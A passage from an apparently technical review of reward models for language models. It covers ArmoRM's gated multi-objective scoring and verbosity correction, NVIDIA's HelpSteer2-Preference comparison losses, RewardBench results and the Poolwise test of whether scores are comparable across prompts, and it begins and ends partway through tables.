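| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | One general score |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
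| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | Safe or unsafe |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | Score from a judge model |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | Shares UltraFeedback's instruction following |

UltraFeedback, which Ganqu Cui and colleagues published in 2023, is the largest of these datasets. OpenAI's GPT-4 rated the responses using written criteria for each objective. Wang and colleagues describe five levels per objective in one place and a scale from 1 to 10 in another, probably because the overall score uses the longer scale. Developers usually convert its ratings into preferences, ranking responses by the overall score or by the average of the other four ratings.

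Using GPT-4 as the judge makes hundreds of thousands of ratings affordable, but a regression model trained on them learns to predict GPT-4's ratings, including its mistakes. In HelpSteer2, ratings from two more people could average out one annotator's odd taste, whereas repeated ratings from GPT-4 wouldn't remove an error that it makes every time. Wang and colleagues kept the helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback as separate objectives because different judges had produced them using different criteria.

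Each response has ratings only for the objectives of its own dataset, and the loss skips the missing ones. The safety row was therefore trained only on BeaverTails, and the five code rows only on CodeUltraFeedback. The finished model still returns all 19 ratings for every response, so it gives even a poem a code readability rating, which no training data supports.

### From raters' scales to outputs near 0 to 1

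To put the datasets on a common scale, Wang and colleagues rescaled all ratings linearly to lie between 0 and 1, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe in BeaverTails. Wang, Xiong and colleagues give the conversion for HelpSteer on the model card, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*:

$$\text{HelpSteer rating} = 5\,r_i - 0.5.$$

A rating of 0 therefore corresponds to an output of 0.1 and a rating of 4 to an output of 0.9. Each point on the raters' scale changes the output by 0.2.

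The card works through a response from HelpSteer's validation set, a list of synonyms for "beautiful".

| Objective | Human rating | Predicted rating | Model output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 3 | 2.78 | 0.66 |
| Correctness | 3 | 2.86 | 0.67 |
| Coherence | 4 | 3.48 | 0.80 |
| Complexity | 2 | 1.38 | 0.38 |
| Verbosity | 2 | 1.30 | 0.36 |

All five predictions for this response are too low, by 0.14 to 0.70 points, but one response isn't enough to judge the model's accuracy. At this stage ArmoRM is still a regression reward model in the full sense, because each output corresponds to a rating on a known scale.

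### Subtracting verbosity

Wang and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's objectives correlate strongly with verbosity, even though the model has a separate verbosity output. NVIDIA claims that regression on several attributes separates verbosity from quality. ArmoRM shows that adding a verbosity output is not enough by itself, but it isn't a clean test of the claim, because its frozen backbone could not learn from the verbosity ratings and GPT-4 may have been biased towards longer answers.

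The correction subtracts a multiple of the predicted HelpSteer verbosity, $r_v$, from each objective:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i r_v, \qquad \text{with } \lambda_i \text{ chosen so that } \mathrm{Corr}_{\mathcal D}(r_i', r_v) = 0.$$

The reference data $\mathcal D$ are the UltraFeedback responses. With Pearson correlation, the solution is $\lambda_i = \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_v)/\mathrm{Var}(r_v)$, the slope of a line that predicts the objective from verbosity. If an objective rises by 0.06 on average when predicted verbosity rises by 0.1, then $\lambda_i$ is 0.6. Wang and colleagues used Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, so they had to find each $\lambda_i$ numerically.

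The correction removes the association with verbosity whatever its cause. If longer answers in UltraFeedback really are more truthful on average, ArmoRM loses that information too. The correction also works only on average over one dataset, so length could still affect the score for an objective on particular types of prompt, as with the pooled HelpSteer2 correlations.

### A gate that chooses the weights

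NVIDIA's goodness score uses the same weights for every prompt. Wang and colleagues consider this too rigid, because safety should count most for prompts that tend to elicit harmful answers and hardly at all for mathematics problems. They call their alternative a mixture of experts, a term for networks in which a small component, the gate, sets how much each of several parts contributes.

The gate takes the backbone's features for the prompt alone, $f(x)$, and returns 19 weights that are non-negative and sum to one. The final score is the weighted sum of the corrected objectives:

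$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y), \qquad g_i(x) \ge 0, \quad \sum_i g_i(x) = 1.$$

The gate doesn't receive the response, so it gives the same weights to any two responses to the same prompt. It also adds almost no computation, because the backbone already computes $f(x)$ when it processes the prompt before the response.

No dataset records the correct weights for a prompt, so Wang and colleagues trained the gate on comparisons. With the backbone and the regression layer frozen, they minimised a Bradley-Terry loss with a scale factor $c$:

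$$L_{\text{gate}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(c\,[R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

The factor $c$ starts at 100 and is learned along with the gate. Without it, the scores would be too close together for the loss to work well. The whole HelpSteer scale covers an output range of only 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so even a perfect response would have only about a 69 percent probability of being preferred to a terrible one. With $c = 100$, a gap of 0.05 gives a preference probability of 99.3 percent.

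The gate's training set combines roughly a million preference pairs from ten datasets. UltraFeedback supplies 340,000 of them and HelpSteer 37,000, in both cases from ratings converted into preferences. Wang and colleagues therefore rely on conversion in the second stage, although they criticise it in the first for discarding information. The gate has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and about 6.3 million weights, some 80 times as many as the regression layer. Training it took less than ten minutes on a single graphics processor.

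### Two prompts, two sets of weights

An example with invented numbers shows how the gate can change a ranking. Suppose there are only three objectives (helpfulness, correctness and safety) and their scores have already been corrected for verbosity. One user asks how to break into a car, and another asks for the solution to an equation. Each prompt has two responses, a full answer and a polite refusal.

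The gate gives weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 for the risky prompt, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for the mathematical prompt. With the risky prompt's weights, the full answer about the car scores $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.40$. The table shows each response's score under both sets of weights, including the set that the gate would not give for that response's prompt.

| Response | Helpfulness, correctness, safety | Score with risky-prompt weights | Score with maths weights |
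| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car, full answer | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Car, refusal | 0.3, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Equation, solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Equation, refusal | 0.3, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

With the right weights for each prompt, the refusal scores higher for the car and the solution scores higher for the equation. Swapping the weights reverses both rankings. A developer who had to use the same weights for every prompt could find a compromise that works for these four responses, but finding one is harder with 19 objectives and a million pairs.

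The two refusals have identical predicted ratings, but refusing to help a thief scores 0.81 and refusing to solve an equation scores 0.49. The second is a worse response, so a lower score is reasonable. But the gate determines the size of the difference, and its training does not check that size, because prompt offsets do not affect the Bradley-Terry loss. If one objective is near 0.8 for every response to a prompt and another is near 0.2, moving weight from the first to the second lowers all the scores and leaves the gaps between them almost unchanged. The gate can therefore introduce prompt offsets, although the requirement that the weights sum to one limits their size.

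### Why the final score isn't a rating

Substituting the formulas into one another gives

$$R(x,y) = \Big[\sum_i g_i(x)\,(w_i - \lambda_i w_v)\Big]^\top f(x,y),$$

where $w_v$ is the verbosity row. The original Bradley-Terry model also scored a response by multiplying these features by a vector of weights, but it used the same vector for every prompt. ArmoRM builds a new vector for each prompt out of 19 ingredients. Comparisons shaped the features and taught the gate how to mix the ingredients, and ratings determined only the ingredients themselves.

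ArmoRM's final score mixes GPT-4's ratings of honesty with human ratings of coherence and a safety label, in proportions that differ between prompts, and then subtracts an adjustment for verbosity. A score of 0.6 is therefore not a predicted rating on any rater's scale, even though the model has "absolute rating" in its name. The score can also fall outside the range of 0 to 1 given in a comment in the model card's code, because a linear layer's output has no upper or lower limit and the subtraction can push a low score below zero.

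The final score isn't quite a Bradley-Terry score either, because the released model returns $R$ without the factor $c$. If $c$ stayed near its starting value, a gap of 0.05 between two responses would mean that raters almost certainly prefer the higher-scoring one, but the same gap would be a tiny difference in reward if $R$ were used directly in training. The missing factor matters for Quantile Reward Policy Optimization, which uses ArmoRM as a training signal, while the offsets matter for pooled selection.

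*reward-lens* reports that the released weights contain the regression layer with its 19 rows, the gate, and a matrix that applies the verbosity correction. Its software represents the reward as a single direction in feature space, which for ArmoRM is the plain average of the 19 rows. The average gaps of 0.02 to 0.10 that it measured therefore seem to leave out the gate and the verbosity correction. They indicate the order of magnitude, but gaps in the actual score could be somewhat larger or smaller.

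### RewardBench and the value of the gate

ArmoRM scores 89.0 on RewardBench with Prior Sets, while the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone scores 83.6. In the conference version of their paper, Wang and colleagues added a variant of ArmoRM that learns one fixed set of weights for all prompts and keeps the same objectives, verbosity correction and training set-up.

| Model | With Prior Sets | Without | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
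| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry | 83.6 | 84.7 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| ArmoRM, fixed weights | 84.9 | 86.1 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 |
| ArmoRM, gate | 89.0 | 90.8 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |

Of the 5.4 points between the first and last rows, 4.1 come from the gate, which varies the weights with the prompt. It raises the Chat Hard score by 14.5 points and lowers the Chat score by 2.5. The 19 regressions, the verbosity correction and the additional training pairs together account for only 1.3 points. Some of that gain may have little to do with ratings. For example, the pairs include 80,000 from a dataset of step-by-step mathematical solutions, and the fixed-weight version gains most on Reasoning.

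These results support the gate, but they provide little evidence about whether ratings are better training data than comparisons. Training the same gate on top of 19 rows learned from pairs instead of ratings would test this. If that model also reached 89, the ratings would have given the objectives names but added little accuracy.

ArmoRM also beat GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 84.2 as a prompted judge, even though ArmoRM's largest set of ratings came from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suggest using ArmoRM as a cheaper replacement for GPT-4 in annotation. That seems fair for tasks that resemble RewardBench, but they tested ArmoRM on no other benchmark.

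### How interpretable is the score?

For an example prompt about synonyms for "beautiful", Wang and colleagues' model card lists the three coefficients that are largest in magnitude in the final score: 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for UltraFeedback's instruction following. The verbosity coefficient is negative because of the verbosity correction. The largest coefficient is for a rating of computer code, even though the prompt has nothing to do with code.

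The gate's training rewards any mixture that ranks pairs correctly, whatever the objectives are called. The code complexity row probably picks up some property of text that also helps to rank answers about vocabulary. If so, its name doesn't explain the score, and a developer who reads the list as reasons for the score will be misled. The other sixteen coefficients are all below 0.08 in absolute value, so no short list of objectives would explain the score anyway.

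Another difficulty is that very different weights can produce nearly the same scores when objectives are correlated. If two objectives have the same standard deviation $s$ and a correlation of $\rho$, moving a weight of $\delta$ from one to the other changes the score by an amount whose standard deviation is $\delta s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. Human ratings of helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer have a correlation of 0.85, so moving a weight of 0.2 between them changes the score by only about $0.11s$. A high score might come mainly from helpfulness under one set of weights and mainly from correctness under another, and the pairs used to train the gate might provide little evidence for choosing between the two sets.

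The same problem limits how far developers can adjust the score. Someone who suspects that GPT-4's helpfulness ratings are biased can set their weight to zero, but the ratings for truthfulness, honesty and overall quality come from the same judge and may have the same bias. Verbosity is the exception, because Wang and colleagues removed its correlation with every other objective instead of just lowering its weight. In *reward-lens*, making a response three to four times longer without changing its content had almost no effect on ArmoRM's reward, while a confident tone and added formatting raised it. Each test used only two or three pairs, so the results are weak evidence at best.

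Even a perfect set of weights would explain only the last step of the calculation. An 8-billion-parameter network produces a predicted correctness of 0.67, and the objective's name doesn't reveal which features of the response led to it. *reward-lens* traced the score gap between two responses through the network's layers. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, half of the final gap had appeared about 90 percent of the way through, and in ArmoRM after 64 to 78 percent. The paper attributes the difference to ArmoRM's multiple objectives and its gate. That explanation is doubtful because the measurement uses the average of the 19 rows, which bypasses the gate, and because the backbone was trained and frozen before the objectives were fitted to it.

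The ArmoRM paper evaluates only accuracy, so we don't yet know whether the objectives help people. Researchers could test this directly by collecting pairs that ArmoRM ranks wrongly and asking developers to name the responsible objective from the printed coefficients. They would then check whether lowering that objective's weight corrects new errors of the same kind more often than lowering the weight of a random objective.

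## HelpSteer2-Preference: ratings and comparisons collected on the same responses

ArmoRM was trained on both ratings and comparisons, so its results can't establish which is better training data. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference, released in October 2024, allows a more direct test. The annotators who rated the HelpSteer2 responses had also compared the two responses to each prompt, so researchers can train a regression model and a Bradley-Terry model on the same people's judgements of the same text. Wang and colleagues say they left the comparisons out of the original release because they lacked the resources to test their value.

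### Seven options and 7,118 pairs

Annotators first rated both responses from 0 to 4 on the five HelpSteer2 attributes. They then compared the two responses by choosing one of seven options, and wrote down their reason. Six of the options were for judging one response slightly better, better or much better than the other. NVIDIA recorded these as −1, −2 and −3 if the annotator preferred the first response, and as 1, 2 and 3 if they preferred the second. The seventh option was for pairs in which neither response was valid. Wang and colleagues did not offer a tie option because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences.

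Under the guidelines, annotators should put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. In one example, the user asks for a list of four ways to increase oxygen emissions, marked with lower-case letters starting from d. One response uses capital letters and claims that exercise releases oxygen, so the other is "much better". "Slightly better" is for pairs that follow instructions equally well and are equally correct. If two responses are otherwise tied, annotators should prefer the shorter one.

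Three to five annotators compared each pair. NVIDIA kept the three choices that agreed most closely and dropped the pair if these still differed by more than 2 points. For example, a pair with choices of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped because the closest three, −1, 2 and 3, span 4 points. This removed 10 percent of the pairs. For each remaining pair, NVIDIA averaged the three choices and rounded the result to a whole number. The rounded average was 0 for 22 percent of these pairs, usually because annotators disagreed about which response was better, and NVIDIA did not train on them. That left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 for training and 352 for validation.

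The weighted kappa for the raw choices was 0.489, about as low as for helpfulness in the first round of HelpSteer2. It rose to 0.843 after the filtering and to 0.878 without the zeros. As with the ratings, the high final agreement comes from selection, so it doesn't show that people find comparing easier than rating.

### How closely the two labels agree

The overall preference has a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. The ratings differ by one point in 58 percent of slight preferences, and by three or four points in 93 percent of strong preferences. Some of this agreement arises because the same person gave both labels in one sitting, and someone who has just rated two responses 4 and 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. Ratings and comparisons from separate groups of annotators would probably agree less.

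About 27 percent of pairs have equal helpfulness ratings. In 45.5 percent of these, annotators still consistently preferred one response, so comparisons add a label to roughly 12 percent of all pairs. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons capture distinctions too fine for a five-point scale. Conversely, 7.4 percent of pairs have no overall preference even though their helpfulness ratings differ by at least a point.

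However, the filtering can produce consistent preferences by chance. Suppose two responses are equally good and each annotator picks "slightly better" for one of them at random. Three annotators all agree in a quarter of cases. With five annotators, at least three must agree, so keeping the three closest choices always produces a unanimous preference. If one pair in five had five annotators and the rest had three, random choices would give a consistent preference in 40 percent of cases, not far below 45.5. The rule to prefer the shorter response in a tie could also create agreement that has little to do with quality. Training a reward model on the comparisons is a better test of whether they contain anything new.

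### Three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss

Wang and colleagues trained all their models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One regression model predicts all five attributes and another predicts only helpfulness. The Bradley-Terry models differ in how they use the strength of the preference, $m$, which is 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. With $\Delta$ for the score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, the losses for a pair are

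$$L_{\text{regular}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

The regular loss does not account for the strength of a preference. The margin loss, which Meta used for Llama 2, favors a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, counts a "much better" pair as if it appeared three times in the training data.

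Suppose annotators found one response much better, so $m = 3$. If the model scores that response 1 point higher than the other, the regular loss is 0.313 and the scaled loss is three times that, 0.940. The table adds the margin loss and a case where the model gets the order badly wrong.

| Model's gap when $m = 3$ | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (right order) | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
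| −3 (wrong order) | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss always falls as the gap widens. Its high value in the first row is therefore unlikely to push a model away from predictions that are already correct, at least for the pair itself, although Wang and colleagues suggest that it could. Training depends on the slope of the loss, and at a gap of 1 the slopes are similar, 0.88 for margin and 0.81 for scaled. At a gap of −3 they are 1.00 and 2.86. The scaled loss therefore concentrates training on clear preferences that the model gets wrong. Wang and colleagues also expect it to be less sensitive to annotation errors, which are more common among slight preferences.

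### A tie between regression and Bradley-Terry

The table gives accuracy on the core sections of RewardBench. The last four models started from the helpfulness-only regression model instead of directly from Llama.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
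| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then regular | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Regression, then margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Regression, then scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Same, weights extrapolated | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

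The best regression model scores 93.0 and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch scores 92.7. If we treat the benchmark's items as a random sample, each overall score has a standard error of about half a point, so the difference is too small to separate the models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the type of label matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in it, including the strength of a preference. The results support the claim about label type better than the claim about using all the information, because the margin loss also uses preference strength and did no better than the regular loss.

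All these scores are probably a little too high. For each training run, Wang and colleagues evaluated the final checkpoint and the three with the lowest validation loss, and reported whichever scored best on RewardBench. This affects every row, so it matters more for the absolute scores than for the comparison between loss functions.

The regression and Bradley-Terry models were trained on matched prompts and responses, but the regression models received more training. They made two passes through about 20,000 rated responses. The Bradley-Terry models made one pass through 6,766 pairs, or about 13,500 responses, because a second pass led to overfitting. As a result, training took 24 hours on an eight-processor machine for regression and 8 hours for Bradley-Terry. A developer who has both kinds of label could therefore get about the same RewardBench score from comparisons with a third of the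 compute.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the annotators' written reasons were useful. They trained models to read both responses, write a justification and then name the better one. The best of these scored 88.1, while a version that only named the winner scored 90.0. With fewer than 7,000 examples, learning to write the justification seems to have made the task harder.

### Regression first, then comparisons

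The best results come from using the ratings first and then the comparisons. Training the helpfulness-only regression model further with the scaled loss raises its score from 93.0 to 93.7.

This gain could come from the comparisons themselves or just from a second round of training with a different loss. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues repeated the second round with pairs made from the HelpSteer2 ratings. The resulting model scored 92.9, slightly below the regression model it started from. Converting ratings into preferences can't add information, and here changing the loss didn't help either.

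Wang and colleagues conclude that ratings and comparisons contain complementary information. But the comparisons may help only because they are a second, noisy measurement of the same thing. Collecting another round of ratings from the same annotators and training on them would help distinguish the two explanations. If that also produced a score of 93.7, comparisons would have no advantage over more ratings.

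In the reverse order, a scaled Bradley-Terry model trained further by regression on helpfulness scored 92.2, below the 93.0 from regression alone. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower score to a mismatch in scale. The Bradley-Terry scores run from about −35 to 5, but the ratings run from 0 to 4, so regression begins with very large errors. One could test this explanation by rescaling the scores before the second stage, or by fitting a new final layer first.

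The last step to 94.1 involves no further training. If $w_{\text{reg}}$ are the regression model's weights and $w_{\text{BT}}$ the weights after the comparison stage, the final model continues in the same direction:

$$w = w_{\text{reg}} + 1.52\,(w_{\text{BT}} - w_{\text{reg}}).$$

Wang and colleagues picked 1.52 after trying nearly thirty values. If they chose it by RewardBench score, as they chose the checkpoints, some of the 0.4-point gain is probably luck.

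After submitting the paper, Wang and colleagues learned that 42 of their prompts, about 0.4 percent of the data, shared a sequence of seven words with a RewardBench prompt. Removing these prompts lowered the RewardBench score from 93.7 to 93.3. The researchers point out that the reward model could not have memorised the answers, because the responses came from different models. If they are right that contamination is negligible, the drop is mostly noise, so the 0.7-point gain from the comparison stage is suggestive but not conclusive.

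NVIDIA released the final model as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. It narrowly leads Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B overall but trails it on Chat Hard, 85.7 to 91.4. The two models are within 2.2 points of each other on the parts of that section where people chose the correct answers, but NVIDIA's model trails by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 chose them. Skywork's training data include GPT-4's judgements, so part of its advantage may come from having learned GPT-4's preferences.

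### Losing the rating scale

The regression model at the start of this process predicts ratings from 0 to 4. On RewardBench responses, the final model's scores range from −33.5 to 2.65. The comparison stage uses no ratings, and its loss does not keep helpful responses near 4 or unhelpful ones near 0. Because each pair has only one label, the loss also keeps falling as the preferred response's score rises further above the other's, and extrapolating the weights can widen this gap further. Training with both losses together, as in the later model SMORM, is one way to preserve the rating scale.

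Wang and colleagues contrast this with their regression models, which they call well calibrated because predicted scores typically stay between 0 and 4 and each value has a meaning, such as 3 for mostly helpful. By contrast, a response that their final model scores at −15 is equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected response in a RewardBench pair.

Staying within the range is weak evidence of calibration. The final model's scores could be mapped onto the same range with a formula,

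$$s = 4\,\frac{r + 33.5}{36.15},$$

which turns −15 into 2.05. Every RewardBench response would then score between 0 and 4, but a score of 2.05 would not mean that people rate the response at about 2. A real test would collect the validation responses with predictions near 3 and check whether their average human rating is also near 3, and then repeat this for other scores and for different types of prompt.

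Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering training data, because a developer can keep every response above a fixed threshold, and Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning, because they are slightly more accurate. A fixed threshold works only if a score of 3 indicates the same quality on different prompts, which RewardBench doesn't test.

### What HelpSteer2 had credited to regression

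In the matched experiment, predicting helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, compared with 92.4 for predicting all five attributes, even though Wang and colleagues chose the weights for the five-attribute model on RewardBench itself. This gives little support to what the original HelpSteer2 paper argued, that regression on several attributes helps to keep length out of the score. However, the difference is small, and RewardBench isn't designed to detect length bias, so the separate verbosity output may still help in ways this benchmark doesn't measure. A model can score highly without that output, and predicting only helpfulness doesn't require developers to choose weights.

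The choice of base model had a larger effect than the choice of loss. NVIDIA's earlier five-attribute model, built on Llama 3 70B, scored 88.8. Training the newer Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the same ratings raised the score by 3.6 points to 92.4, slightly better than Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which is almost five times as large. The tie between ratings and comparisons therefore suggests that the early success of NVIDIA's regression models came more from careful annotation and strong base models than from regression.

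### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 gives the reward model four responses to each prompt. In five of its six sections, only one response is correct, so guessing gives 25 percent accuracy. These sections cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety and staying on topic. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well on it, a reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups must be larger than the spread among the correct answers. Malik and colleagues included this section to test the size of score gaps as well as their direction, though only between responses to the same prompt.

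*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports results for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, ArmoRM, and FsfairX, the Bradley-Terry model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone. The last column averages seven benchmarks, including the three shown.

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | Average of seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FsfairX | 84.7 | 62.9 | 70.5 | 67.5 |
| ArmoRM | 90.4 | 66.5 | 69.2 | 67.4 |
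| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 93.9 | 76.7 | 72.2 | 71.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 75.8 | 68.5 | 70.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 85.8 |

NVIDIA's hybrid holds up fairly well, with the highest RewardBench 2 score of the four 2024 models in the table. ArmoRM does not hold up as a gain over its backbone. It leads by 5.7 points on RewardBench and 3.6 on RewardBench 2, but the two are level on average across all seven benchmarks, and ArmoRM is about one point behind when RewardBench is excluded. Much of the gain from its ratings and gate seems specific to RewardBench. Neither the comparison nor Malik and colleagues' list of leading models has a score for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward.

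The newer Skywork model in the last row has 8 billion parameters and uses only the regular Bradley-Terry loss. Its developers trained it on 26 million preference pairs, selected with the help of human annotators and language models. Another version reaches 86.5 on RewardBench 2. These results come from the developers, but Malik and colleagues also list 84.1 for the model in the table. Liu and colleagues also found that among reward models based on Gemma-2-27B, no variant with a modified loss beat the original on average, though they caution that this may not apply to other models. Like HelpSteer2-Preference, these results suggest that better data help more than a different loss.

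A high score on RewardBench 2 doesn't guarantee a good policy. For 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the results of picking the best of 16 responses. With PPO, this relationship didn't hold when the reward model and the policy came from separate lines of fine-tuning, even though both derived from Llama 3.1 8B. The policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. A reward model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT raised this to 60.2 despite scoring only 49.8 on RewardBench 2, while one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised it only to 54.5 despite scoring 72.9.

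### NVIDIA's move to comparisons

NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has comparisons but no ratings of individual responses. Annotators chose from the same seven options and wrote a short reason for their choice, so the labels still record the strength of each preference, which the scaled loss uses. The samples now include code, science and 13 languages other than English, and NVIDIA required relevant degrees, work experience or language skills for the specialist parts. More than 6,400 people took part.

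The best conventional reward model trained on these data, based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, scores 82.4 on RM-Bench, about 10 points more than Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. Wang and colleagues no longer consider RewardBench relevant for the strongest models, because those models score above 95 and the benchmark contains formatting clues. In its mathematics items, for example, correct solutions put the final answer in a box and incorrect ones put it after a heading, so a reward model can pick the right one without checking the mathematics. This may have inflated the Reasoning scores of every model in this section, whether it learned from ratings or comparisons.

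## Poolwise: whether scores can be compared across prompts

Wang and colleagues claim in *HelpSteer2* that a response with a regression score of 4 on one prompt is better than a response with a 2 on another, but that Bradley-Terry scores can't be compared this way because they can be shifted by a different amount for each prompt. They did not test either claim. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's Poolwise protocol makes a test possible by measuring how well a reward model selects responses from a pool that spans many prompts. In their results, regression has some advantage, but Bradley-Terry scores are much more comparable across prompts than the loss guarantees.

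### Three senses of calibration

Developers who call a reward model calibrated may mean any of these:

- The scores stay within the rating scale, which is 0 to 4 for HelpSteer2.
- Responses with a predicted rating of 3 have an average human rating of 3, and the same holds for other predictions.
- Two responses with the same score are equally good on average, even if they answer different kinds of prompt.

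A reward model's scores can be right on average without being comparable across prompts. Suppose a model predicts 3 for a hundred limericks and a hundred answers to tax questions, and people rate the limericks 3.5 and the tax answers 2.5 on average. The average rating across all two hundred responses is 3, as predicted, but a developer who filters by score will keep too many tax answers and too few limericks. Conversely, adding 10 to every score of a perfect model makes every prediction wrong but leaves comparisons between prompts correct.

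Scores can be comparable across prompts and still be useless for selecting responses. A model that gives every HelpSteer2 response 2.87, the dataset's average helpfulness, is calibrated in all three senses but doesn't separate good responses from bad ones. A test for pooled selection therefore has to reward this separation as well as comparability.

### Keeping the top 30 percent of a pool

Poolwise does this by looking at what a model selects. It takes a pool of $N$ responses with quality labels the model hasn't seen, keeps the $K$ responses with the highest scores, and averages their labels $u_i$:

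$$U_q = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in S_q} u_i, \qquad K = \mathrm{round}(qN),$$

where $S_q$ is the set of responses kept and $q$ is usually 0.3. The protocol reports within-prompt accuracy separately.

The invented pool below has two responses to each of five prompts, so the top 30 percent is three responses. The two models' scores differ only by an offset shared by both responses to a prompt, −1 on the first prompt and +2 on the fourth.

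| Prompt | Ratings | Scores, model A | Scores, model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4, 3 | 3.6, 3.1 | 2.6, 2.1 |
| 2 | 4, 2 | 3.5, 2.3 | 3.5, 2.3 |
| 3 | 3, 1 | 2.8, 1.5 | 2.8, 1.5 |
| 4 | 2, 1 | 2.2, 1.4 | 4.2, 3.4 |
| 5 | 2, 0 | 2.0, 0.8 | 2.0, 0.8 |

Both models have a within-prompt accuracy of 100 percent. Model A keeps both responses to prompt 1 and the better response to prompt 2. These three responses have an average rating of 3.67, the highest possible. Model B keeps both responses to prompt 4 and the better response to prompt 2, which have an average rating of 2.33, barely above the 2.20 that random selection would give.

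Centring subtracts each prompt's mean score from the scores of its responses. The two models' scores are then identical, and both models keep the better responses to prompts 2, 3 and 5, where the gaps between scores are widest. These responses have an average rating of 3.00, so centring raises the average for model B and lowers it for model A. Comparing the results with and without centring therefore shows whether the differences in a model's mean scores between prompts help or hurt selection overall.

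The main pool in Poolwise comes from HelpSteer's validation set, where annotators rated each response independently of the others. It has 378 prompts with four responses each, so the top 30 percent is 454 of 1,512 responses. Random selection gives an average helpfulness of 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings gives 3.73. Differences between reward models must fit within this 0.9-point range.

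### Training with correct, permuted and omitted prompt means

The training experiments build on the split of the regression loss into a within-prompt part and a prompt-mean part. In symbols, for $n$ responses to one prompt with scores $r_j$, ratings $h_j$ and errors $e_j = r_j - h_j$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2,$$

where a bar marks the average over the prompt's responses. If two responses rated 4 and 3 get scores of 3.5 and 2.9, the errors are −0.5 and −0.1. The within-prompt part is 0.04, the prompt-mean part is 0.09, and the total is 0.13.

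Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models with three versions of this loss. The first used each prompt's correct mean rating $\bar h$, the second used the mean rating of a different prompt, and the third omitted the prompt-mean part. The permuted means in the second version serve as a control because they still tie the scores to the rating scale but contain no information about the prompt. If any target for the mean were enough to improve selection, the permuted means would improve it too.

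They started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and trained on all four responses to each of 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. They trained each version five times with different random seeds and tested it on 1,123 other prompts.

| Model and prompt means | Average rating of top 30% | Within-prompt accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
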